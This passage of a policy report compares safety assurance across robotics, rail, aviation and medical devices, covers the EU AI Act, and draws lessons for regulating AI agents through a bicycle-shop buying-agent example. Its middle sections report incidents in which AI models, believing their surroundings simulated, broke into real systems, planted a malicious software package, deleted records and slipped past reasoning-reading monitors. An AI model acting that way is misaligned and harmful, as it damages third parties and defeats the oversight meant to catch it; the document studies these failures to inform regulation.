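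However, sectors that share a method share its weaknesses. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that for software, IEC 61508 and the car industry's ISO 26262 rely, like DO-178C, on rigorous development instead of measured failure rates. Khlaaf argues that this is not enough for a learned component, because its design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. The FAA and the European railway standards committee have reached similar conclusions.

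Practical experience is better evidence that sectors discovered the same principle independently. Metro builders fenced off their tracks in the 1980s, and mining companies closed their haul roads to ordinary traffic nearly three decades later. Their problems and equipment differed, but both found it easier to keep obstacles away than to build a machine that could recognise them all.

### What six British bodies wanted to see

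The September 2024 workshop in Manchester allowed a more direct comparison. The speakers came from the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, RSSB, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority. No medical regulator took part. Discussion groups considered four robotic systems: a ground vehicle that looks for landslips beside a railway, a robot that photographs a radioactive room, a pair of underwater robots that inspect the poles of a pier, and a drone that finds and extinguishes fires.

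According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, participants from several sectors wanted a mixture of simulation, physical tests and real-world trials. They also wanted a systematic hazard analysis and evidence that the robot could handle failures on its own, for example through hardware that compensates for software faults. Other requests included a safety case begun early in the design, with explicit assumptions and evidence that the AI and the safety system are independent.

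Some of these expectations are hard to combine. Participants wanted proof that operators could intervene, but also safety mechanisms that would work without human oversight. Both make sense for a robot that sometimes loses contact with its operator, but the developer has to decide how much safety credit to claim for each.

The groups' other concerns depended on the robot. The rail group thought people often handle trespassers better than robots do. The nuclear group worried that mapping errors could cause missed inspections, and the drone group raised concerns about cybersecurity.

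The workshop shows that the bodies have similar concerns, but not that they would accept the same evidence. The published answers are anonymous, so a reader cannot tell whether all six bodies wanted a particular item. The answers also don't include pass marks. The organisers propose "reference assurance cases", templates that developers in different sectors could adapt. These could save a lot of work, but a developer might fill one in without checking that the template's argument fits the robot.

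### Guidance for every sector

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network of engineers, academics and regulators, has written voluntary objectives for autonomous systems in any sector. SCSC (2022) sorts them into three levels: the individual computation, the design around it and the complete machine or service. In a medical application, the computation might classify a scan as benign or malignant, while the surrounding design checks image quality and compares several classifiers.

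SCSC expects even the best learned component to make errors far more often than conventional safety-critical software, by orders of magnitude. The surrounding design therefore has to tolerate wrong outputs, and SCSC gives three examples of how it might:

- A conventional program checks each output, and the component tries again if the output is implausible.
- Several learned components work in parallel and vote.
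- A safety switch hands control to a conventional program that performs less well but is always safe.

A strict checker may reject useful answers, and components trained on much the same data may make the same mistakes. The safety switch needs a conventional program that is always safe, which is much easier to write for a robot on the ground than for an aircraft in flight.

SCSC acknowledges that its objectives rest more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use". Its example of how to adjust the work to the risk has only two levels. For software, it takes these from DO-178C, using level D for the least critical uses and level A for the most critical.

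Hawkins and colleagues recommend that developers read their guidance alongside the SCSC's. The two overlap, but both leave out matters that a regulator has to settle. Hawkins and colleagues exclude what happens after deployment, groups of machines that work together, and legal and ethical questions. The SCSC's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) says very little about the law and does not address staff competence or the details of certification. Either document can help a developer prepare a better safety case, but neither says when a regulator should accept it.

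### What the rules leave out

No sector has a settled method for approving components that keep learning in operation, although the FDA is willing to consider it. When engineers update a component, they can test the new version on a fixed set of common situations before releasing it. SCSC warns that rare situations are harder to protect, because an update that improves everyday performance may make the component perform worse in a rare emergency. A component that learns as it works has no release step at which to run such tests. Developers can restrict what it may try, but SCSC still describes the relationship between continued learning and the control of changes as "somewhat opaque".

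Frequent small updates cause a related problem. Version 20 may behave very differently from the version 1 that a user trained on, even if no single update was large enough to require more training. SCSC therefore wants developers to consider the combined effect of all updates since the user's last training.

Most sectors require incident reporting, but someone has to notice the incident first. An autonomous machine may damage something else without being damaged itself, as SCSC points out, so its operator may not learn of the accident. Near misses are even easier to overlook. A crew would often have noticed and reported such events. Without a crew, the company has to search the machine's logs for them regularly.

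Regulators also mostly assess one machine at a time. Ten machines in one area can meet in 45 pairs, and 100 machines in 4,950, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Traffic rules help. For example, when two ships under power meet head-on, international collision rules require both to turn to starboard, whichever company made their software. The rules help less when several ships meet at once, and two ships with collision-avoidance systems could keep changing course in response to each other.

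A single robot may also need approval from two regulators. Suppose a railway hires a drone to look for landslips. At SAIL III, the drone may lose control about once in 1,000 flight hours. The aviation authority judges that rate by the danger to people below and to other aircraft. If one in 1,000 of those losses of control led to a fatal collision with a train, there would be one such accident per million flight hours, ten times the rate set by the looser of the two failure targets in rail law. Those targets cover the railway's own electronic functions, so they may not apply to the drone, but the railway would still have to control the hazard. It could not rely on the flight authorisation alone, because the aviation authority did not assess the risk to trains. The railway would also need to hear about later changes to the drone's software, even if the aviation authority did not object to them.

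Finally, the provisions that deal most directly with autonomy are often voluntary. Voluntary texts can be revised quickly, and some acquire legal force indirectly, as EASA's guidance has in particular aircraft projects. British safety regulators likewise consider established good practice when they judge what is reasonably practicable. But these legal effects depend on a regulator examining the particular machine. Until then, a careless company can ignore a voluntary text and avoid costs that its careful competitors bear.

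### How the EU AI Act applies to regulated products

The EU AI Act sets common requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data, records, human oversight and robustness. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives businesses more time but does not materially reduce their work, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

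AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law for that sector requires an outside body to assess the product. The 2026 amendments exclude AI that only assists users or improves performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that plans a robot's cleaning schedule would normally be excluded, but software that stops the robot when a person approaches would not.

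The effect on high-risk products depends on which section of the Act's Annex I lists the law for their sector:

| Product | Section | How the high-risk requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | A | Directly, as part of the assessment under device law | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, including industrial robots | B, since July 2026 | The Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
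| Aircraft, trains and marine equipment | B | The Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes sector rules | No fixed date |

The duty for machinery is stronger than the one for aviation, because the new machinery rules must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. If the Commission misses the date, only the existing machinery rules will apply to AI in machinery. In aviation, EASA has begun the work by drafting specifications in response to the Act.

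A type of medical device on the market before August 2028 can generally stay on sale without meeting the new requirements until its maker significantly changes the design. The whole type qualifies if even one unit is on the market before that date. This keeps useful devices available to hospitals but also gives makers a reason to launch early and then postpone improvements.

The European Union also lets member states permit real-world tests of AI in Section B products, under a plan that the maker and the relevant authority agree on. These tests could help railways gather evidence about open track that driverless metros cannot provide.

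### General-purpose models and scarce assessors

Once the high-risk requirements apply, a company that builds a medical device on another company's language model will need a written agreement with the model's supplier. The agreement must cover the information, technical access and other help that the device maker needs to comply. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The 2026 amendments introduce fines for breaking this duty.

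The written agreement is an improvement for device makers, but the provision does not specify how much notice a supplier must give before an update or how long it must keep the old version available. A small device maker may not be able to negotiate good terms with a large AI company. The duty also does not apply directly to Section B products, and it is not among the provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law, so the maker of a factory robot that uses a language model may get no comparable help.

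Supervision is also divided. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but not systems related to products covered by Annex I. The national authorities for those products will have to judge systems whose most complicated part came from a kind of company they do not usually deal with.

People who can assess both a product and its AI are already scarce. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices intend to seek designation under the AI Act, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), citing the bodies' association. DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies and campaigned for fewer assessments, but the shortage would be a problem whichever law applied. Many flag states and some railway assessors may also lack this expertise.

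The 2026 amendments let an assessment body make one application for designation under both the AI Act and the law for its sector. This reduces paperwork but does not train assessors. Notified bodies that already assess Section A products must apply by 28 January 2028. The new list of specialisms for assessors includes generative AI and "Agentic AI", so a body could seek designation for technologies that have no agreed safety tests.

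### One law or many?

Industry groups wanted to move every product in Section A to Section B, and the European Parliament supported them in March 2026. The final agreement in May moved only machinery. The lobby group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed this in *AI omnibus* (2026) but complained that medical devices still fell under both laws. Its upper estimate of the saving for a typical small machinery maker was €600,000 in the first year.

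The case for sector rules is that the evidence has to suit the product. Tests of a feeding-tube detector are little help in deciding how to test a runway camera. Two laws can also define the same thing differently, as they do with a "substantial modification" to a medical device. But the Act makes its requirements part of the sector's own assessment, and one notified body can assess both sets of requirements if authorities have confirmed that it is qualified. DIGITALEUROPE acknowledges this, but elsewhere in the same document it goes too far by saying that makers must go through two separate assessments. Makers face two mainly when they cannot find a body qualified to do both.

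Supporters of a single law worry about gaps and delay. TÜV AI.Lab, a German testing organisation, found that 11 of the 12 laws then in Section A had no requirements specific to AI. The testing industry predicted that moving these laws out of Section A would leave a gap of five to ten years. The industry has a financial interest because it would earn money from more assessments, but 32 civil society organisations, including consumer and patient-care groups, raised similar objections.

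Caroli argues in *The Pandora box is officially open* that one set of technical standards would serve every sector, whereas the alternative requires the Commission to amend twelve laws separately. Under that alternative, experts who had spent years writing common standards could no longer apply them in the same way in their own industries. A standards expert replied that new sector laws would lead to new sector standards, so industry would still help write the details, but agreed that the process would take longer.

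DIGITALEUROPE expects any extra delay to be negligible because the Commission can use secondary legislation. Aviation suggests otherwise, since EASA still has no binding rules on machine learning five years after its first guidance. The machinery compromise partly addresses this problem by setting a deadline and a minimum level of protection while leaving the details to the sector.

For medical devices and other Section A products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where sector law already gives equivalent protection, so that makers need not meet overlapping requirements. But this power covers only certain articles of the Act, and the rule on when a modified system needs a new assessment is not among them. The conflict over retrained medical models will therefore remain unless legislators resolve it.

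## What could regulators of general-purpose AI agents take from these rules?

Most of the instruments that regulators use for drones, trains and ships could also apply to general-purpose AI agents, which are systems built on broadly capable models that use software tools to carry out many kinds of task. They suit an agent with a particular job better than they suit the model it runs on. No transport or medical regulator is responsible for an agent working in an ordinary office, and following most government documents on such agents is voluntary.

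### A buying agent for a bicycle workshop

Suppose a bicycle workshop with eight staff uses an agent to buy parts. The agent reads the stock list, emails suppliers, writes short programs to compare prices, and pays. A software company sells the agent as a service and builds it on a large AI developer's model.

A runway camera does one job, and its maker can describe the landing approaches on which it will work. The workshop's model acts as a buyer only because of the instructions and tools it has been given, and it could also write a sales letter or break into a computer. Its operating environment includes every email it receives, and some senders will try to deceive it. The developer may replace the model several times a year. Thousands of other firms may use the same model for other jobs, so one fault can affect them all at once.

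The agent also acts on its own assessment of the situation, which is much of the reason to use one. If the usual supplier has no brake pads, the agent may find another, open an account there and accept terms that nobody at the workshop has read.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes the range of actions open to an agent from its freedom to choose among them. Singapore launched the framework in January 2026 and updated it in May. It is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

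### A domain made of permissions

For an agent, an operational design domain would consist mainly of permitted tasks, tools, data and amounts. Khlaaf proposed borrowing the concept for general-purpose models in 2023. The workshop might set these limits:

| Part of the domain | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reorder parts that the workshop already stocks | An order form that accepts only existing part numbers |
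| Suppliers | Twelve approved firms | The mail server and the payment service |
| Money | £500 an order, £2,000 a week | The payment service |
| Code | Price comparisons only | A separate computer with no internet connection |
| Data | Stock and price lists, but no customer or payroll records | A separate login for the agent |

IMDA recommends enforcing limits outside the model wherever possible. Telling an agent not to use a tool is weaker than blocking its access to the tool. Limits on single actions are not enough, because agents work fast. An agent that placed a £500 order every minute could spend £240,000 in eight hours without breaking the limit on any one order, whereas the weekly limit would stop it at £2,000.

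Permissions do not cover every important thing an agent can do. A payment limit would not stop the agent from emailing an approved supplier and promising to buy all the workshop's tyres there for a year. Some agents operate a computer through its screen and can do almost anything a person can do with a browser, so it is hard to tell from a list of their tools what they might do. And if the owner restricts the agent enough to prevent all of this, it can no longer find a new supplier when the old one runs out of stock.

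Defenders of permissions can reply that an agent could still propose actions it isn't allowed to take. For example, it could find a new supplier and draft the first order, and the owner could approve both. This would make purchases somewhat slower, but only unusual ones.

### When a model misreads its surroundings

Limits that exist only in instructions can fail badly. In 2026, Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In August it found the fourth, from January, among runs the first search had missed.

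Each test gave the model a fictional exercise, to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. They did not state which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic analysed the results in September:

| Model | How it treated its surroundings | What it did |
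|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its written reasoning repeatedly called them simulated, despite clear signs that they were real | Put a malicious package in the main public store of Python software, then used a password or key leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It identified a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, because it was reachable and shared the fictional target's name | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
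| An internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised the mistake |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet analysed in depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort the task |

A camera outside its operational design domain gives a wrong position, but these models kept working competently towards a goal, for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, on a false premise about where they were.

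More information would not necessarily have stopped the models. Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Making the surroundings look more real hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a plain statement of scope might well have prevented that incident.

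In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It now attributes them partly to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything and the normal safeguards are on. That is plausible, but the company is assessing its own products. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

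The lesson for regulators is that the model should not decide whether it is inside its domain. Suppose a fraudster emails the buying agent to say that it is in a test with pretend money. The agent may accept this, but the payment service will still refuse to pay an unknown account.

### Grading agents and grading developers

Assurance levels would match the amount of evidence to the harm an agent could do. IMDA suggests considering, among other things, whether the agent can change data or only read them, whether anyone can undo its actions, and how complex its task is. It describes how Dayos, a software company, graded its IT requests. An agent handles about 60% alone, such as password resets, with regular audits. For another 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between systems, it proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%,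 which include security changes.

The workshop could let its agent place repeat orders alone, ask the owner about new suppliers, and never sign a yearly contract.

Firms can easily set such grades too low. Dayos classes its lowest tier as fully reversible, but the tier includes requests for access to systems, and if the wrong person gets access and reads a confidential file, that can't be undone. A firm that wants to save staff time also has a reason to call an action harmless. Regulators could set default grades for common actions such as payments, deletions and contracts, and require firms to justify any lower grade.

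The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the United States Congress in July 2026, sorts developers into tiers instead. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Duties increase for developers with revenues above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, and again at $5 billion and $10 billion.

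Spending and computing power are easy to check but only roughly indicate danger. An expensive model may be used only to order brake pads, while a cheaper one may be better at hacking. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds, but the summary mentions no power to lower them if smaller models become dangerous. A regulator would probably need to grade the risk of both the model and the job it is given.

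### Trials and updates

Provisional approval would let a firm try an agent under tight limits before relying on it. IMDA recommends introducing agents gradually, and GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did this with coding agents. In October 2025 it gave them only to its own staff, for use on less critical systems, and blocked connections to outside tools. It set up central logging and tested its safeguards before extending access to other agencies.

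At the workshop, the agent might spend its first month drafting orders for the owner to send. In the second, it could pay up to £100 to three suppliers. If it places 20 orders a week for four weeks without a serious mistake, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 4%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take nearly three years without a serious mistake, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then. The software company could gather evidence faster by pooling results from many workshops with the same settings.

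Trials can do harm, as Anthropic's did. Nothing like the MASS Code's provisional certificate exists for testing AI models. Developers could fairly object that they run hundreds of thousands of tests and cannot apply for a certificate for each one. A regulator could instead approve the test facility and check, above all, that it is cut off from the internet. Anthropic has since set its own requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

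The other way to manage a changing model is to agree on its changes in advance, as the FDA does. A plan for the buying agent might let the software company adopt a new model version if the version handles 300 past orders without a serious error and rejects every fake invoice in a separate test. The company would also have to keep the old version available for a month. Passing the 300-order test would suggest a serious-error rate below about 1%.

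Existing proposals for agents and models do not give advance permission for a list of changes. IMDA recommends defining which events trigger a review, such as a new model or tool, and reviewing major changes more thoroughly. The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report when a developer releases a substantially modified model.

Past orders are a limited test in such a plan, because if the new version writes a different email, nobody knows what the supplier would have answered. IMDA treats refinements to an agent's instructions as minor changes, but replacing "cheapest" with "best value" could alter every purchase. Simulated suppliers and a short live trial would reveal some of these effects.

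### What can check an agent?

An independent safety monitor for the workshop could be quite simple. A common fraud is an email that appears to come from a supplier and gives new bank details. The agent might be deceived, but a conventional program that compares the account number with the one on file would block the payment without interpreting the email.

IMDA describes a stricter version at Terminal 3, a data company that uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month, the head of human resources issues a digital authorisation that lists the records the agent may use and the most it may pay. Protected hardware checks every action against the authorisation, and the agent never receives names, salaries or bank details. The description comes from the company itself and includes no figures on how well the system works, but the design closely resembles the governor on the waste-store robot.

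A rule-based monitor cannot tell whether an order makes sense. It would approve an order for 40 inner tubes in the wrong size if the supplier and price were right. A second AI model might notice the mistake, and IMDA suggests using agents to watch other agents. But the 2026 incidents give a reason for caution about relying on AI monitors. Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of its three main incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and a filter from one of its products would have blocked two of the three. But monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because they would have accepted its reasoning that the surroundings were simulated.

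Fog or glare can make a detector and its monitor fail separately, but here the first model's output caused the second model to fail. A safer design would give the monitor the agent's actions and some independent facts, such as last year's sales of inner tubes, but not the agent's explanation.

An agent also needs a fallback state. IMDA suggests refusing an action by default when the approval system fails or when nobody has set a policy for that kind of action. The workshop's agent would then place no new orders, which would do little harm for a day or two. But an agent that stops halfway through a purchase may have paid without confirming the delivery address, so its designers must decide which steps it should finish or reverse.

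### Logs

A useful log would record the model version, the owner's instructions, every email and payment, and each decision by the monitor or a person. IMDA wants logs that nobody can delete. An investigator could then establish that the agent ordered the same wheels twice because the supplier's first confirmation was lost.

Logs record an agent's actions more reliably than its reasons. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that what its models had written was not enough to support the strong claims it had made in July about what they believed.

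The number of records is a more practical objection. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. A first scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A search on this scale is therefore feasible, although a Claude model reviewing a record may overlook the same things as the Claude model that produced it.

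The workshop's logs would also contain suppliers' names and private messages. France's data protection regulator has published a note on agents, and its British and Spanish counterparts have commented on them, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. One reasonable compromise is to keep records of payments and approvals for years but delete the text of most emails much sooner.

### Who answers for the agent?

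IMDA recommends giving every agent its own verifiable identity and tying it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. A person should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 that includes research on agent security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). It also consulted on a paper about identity until 2 April, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Any resulting standards would be voluntary.

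The responsible person at the workshop would be the owner, who cannot inspect the model and may not understand the software company's settings. Naming the owner could simply provide someone to blame. A firm of eight people has nobody to fill most of the roles in IMDA's example of PwC Singapore, which divides responsibility for a report-writing agent among the manager who wants it, a risk team, the developers and the specialists who approve its drafts.

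It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The owner would answer for setting the spending limits and checking deliveries, the software company for making the limits work, and the model's developer for faults in the model. IMDA advises organisations to settle this in contracts, but a bicycle workshop will have to accept whatever terms it is offered, so the law would need to set minimum terms.

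Approval by a named person also helps only if that person pays attention. IMDA suggests measuring how often people reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may come from a careless owner or from a good agent. The software company could find out which by occasionally inserting a false order that triggers no real payment and recording whether the owner stops it.

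### Which incidents would anyone report?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. California has a similar law, which took effect in January 2026. The FRONTIER Act would create a national reporting duty and override state laws on the same subject.

The bill's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. A summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists four kinds: unauthorised access to or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control; and a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a designed evaluation, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic's four incidents involved no stolen weights, and the company found no attempt to conceal evidence. The harm was far below the bill's catastrophic threshold of 50 deaths or serious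 injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers would therefore have to report such incidents as critical only if they counted as "loss of control", which the summary does not define. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises a similar difficulty about the same term in a proposal by OpenAI.

If the buying agent paid £2,000 to a fraudster, the bill wouldn't require any developer to report it. A wider duty could overwhelm the authorities with trivial reports, and firms might hide mistakes for fear of being sued. Aviation and medicine face the same problems and still collect reports of events that fall short of disaster. Firms that use agents could report mistakes to the software company, which would pass on any patterns to the authorities. One workshop that pays an invoice twice may have had bad luck, but if 200 do so in the week after an update, the update is probably at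 fault.

Even a broad duty depends on someone noticing. Anthropic's January incident went undetected for about seven months.

### Safety cases for frontier models

A safety case for the workshop could make a modest claim, for example that the agent cannot lose more than £2,000 a week or reveal customer records. The access controls would provide most of the evidence. A safety case for a frontier model (one of the most capable available) has to cover what the model might do for any user. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked on templates for such cases since 2024.

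In the same year, Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The 2026 incidents bear on the first three. Mythos 5 was able to break into real systems, and the controls failed because one connection was open. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, which weakens any argument from trustworthiness that relies on similar checks.

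A general-purpose model has no single use or setting for a safety case to cover, so a sensible approach is to split the argument. The developer's case would cover extreme harms in any use. The software company's case would cover the buying agent and state which parts of the developer's case it relies on. The developer also chooses the evidence, so an assessor should be paid to look for flaws.

The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to retain a licensed independent verifier, somewhat like a railway assessor, with access to their unredacted records. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The developer would choose and presumably pay the verifier, as a railway company does its assessor. Because this could compromise the verifiers' independence, the bill would have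 Congress's auditors report on it every year.

The bill's safety standard is weaker than the British one for nuclear plants. Verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could pass with a large risk that would be cheap to remove. Under the British test, the developer would have to remove that risk.

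### What governments can already do

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but they must assess and reduce the risks, and the Commission can intervene if they do not.

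The test incidents raised the question of how far these powers reach. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, which Euronews called the rules' first enforcement test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January.

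The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during tests. If they are right, the law would apply to a model once it was on sale, but not to an earlier attack it carried out on someone from inside a laboratory. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

The United States relies on cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026, asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, although companies may find it hard to refuse the request. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that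 the government does not plan to publish the framework it uses to vet the models. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether a model that passed met a demanding standard.

| Instrument | Main provision | Legal status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers assess risks; the Commission can evaluate, restrict and fine | Binding |
| US executive order | Government access to models before release | Voluntary for developers |
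| FRONTIER Act | Published frameworks, independent verifiers, emergency orders | Bill; in House committees when last reported in September |
| US Senate draft | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Draft; no text published as of September |
| Singapore's agent framework, version 1.5 | Limits, oversight, testing and monitoring for agents | Voluntary |
| NIST agent standards | Security and identity of agents | In development; voluntary |

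The Senate draft comes closest to an approval system. It would let the government stop the release of certain models, and a company could challenge the decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a model without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it in an emergency, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for renewable periods of 90 days after a full one. Such an order could also stop the company from using the model internally, which would matter for incidents like those of 2026.

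### The case against approving models like products

Many people who want safe AI think product approval is the wrong way to regulate it. Approval is meant to establish whether a product is safe for its intended use, and a general-purpose model has no intended use. A regulator that approved the workshop's model would have learned little about how it buys bicycle parts, and nothing about how the next firm would use it. On this view, the law should regulate uses and hold whoever deploys an agent liable for the damage it causes.

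A second objection is that reviews take time. The White House had considered a review period of 90 days before settling on 30. If a developer releases a new version every three months, a 90-day review would end just as the next version was ready, and users would keep the old version's faults in the meantime. Reviews also cost money, which large companies can spare more easily than smaller ones. OpenAI itself asked Congress in September for compulsory evaluations before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The request may be sincere, but rules that a leading company requests deserve a close reading. Khan found that under OpenAI's June proposal, the compulsory evaluation could not block a release and would lapse at a deadline.

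Critics can also argue that the tests are weak. If Anthropic's own staff, with full access to Mythos 5, did not foresee what it would do, a government inspector with less access and less time probably would not have either. A certificate might then make customers less careful.

These are strong arguments against a single, permanent approval of a model for every purpose, but weaker ones against any control before release. Liability works poorly when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, and in the 2026 incidents no customer had deployed anything, so rules about how models are used would not have applied. Unreliable tests are also a reason to limit what a model can access, and regulators can require such limits without predicting its behaviour.

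One alternative is to supervise the company, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, with its spending thresholds and its audits of each developer's procedures. Safety regulators already supervise organisations more than critics of "product-style" rules sometimes suggest. Aviation authorities approve operators and operations as well as aircraft, and a nuclear licence covers an organisation and its site. A weakness of supervising the company is that a well-run developer can still release a dangerous model.

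Thousands of small firms could not each apply for permission to use a buying agent, and no authority could process the applications. Under European drone law, authorities have assessed some common kinds of flight in advance. A regulator could do the same for common kinds of agent, such as one that reorders stock from approved suppliers within a weekly limit. The software company would show once that its product enforces those limits, and each firm would only have to leave them switched on. A firm that wanted its agent to negotiate contracts or borrow money would need a separate assessment.
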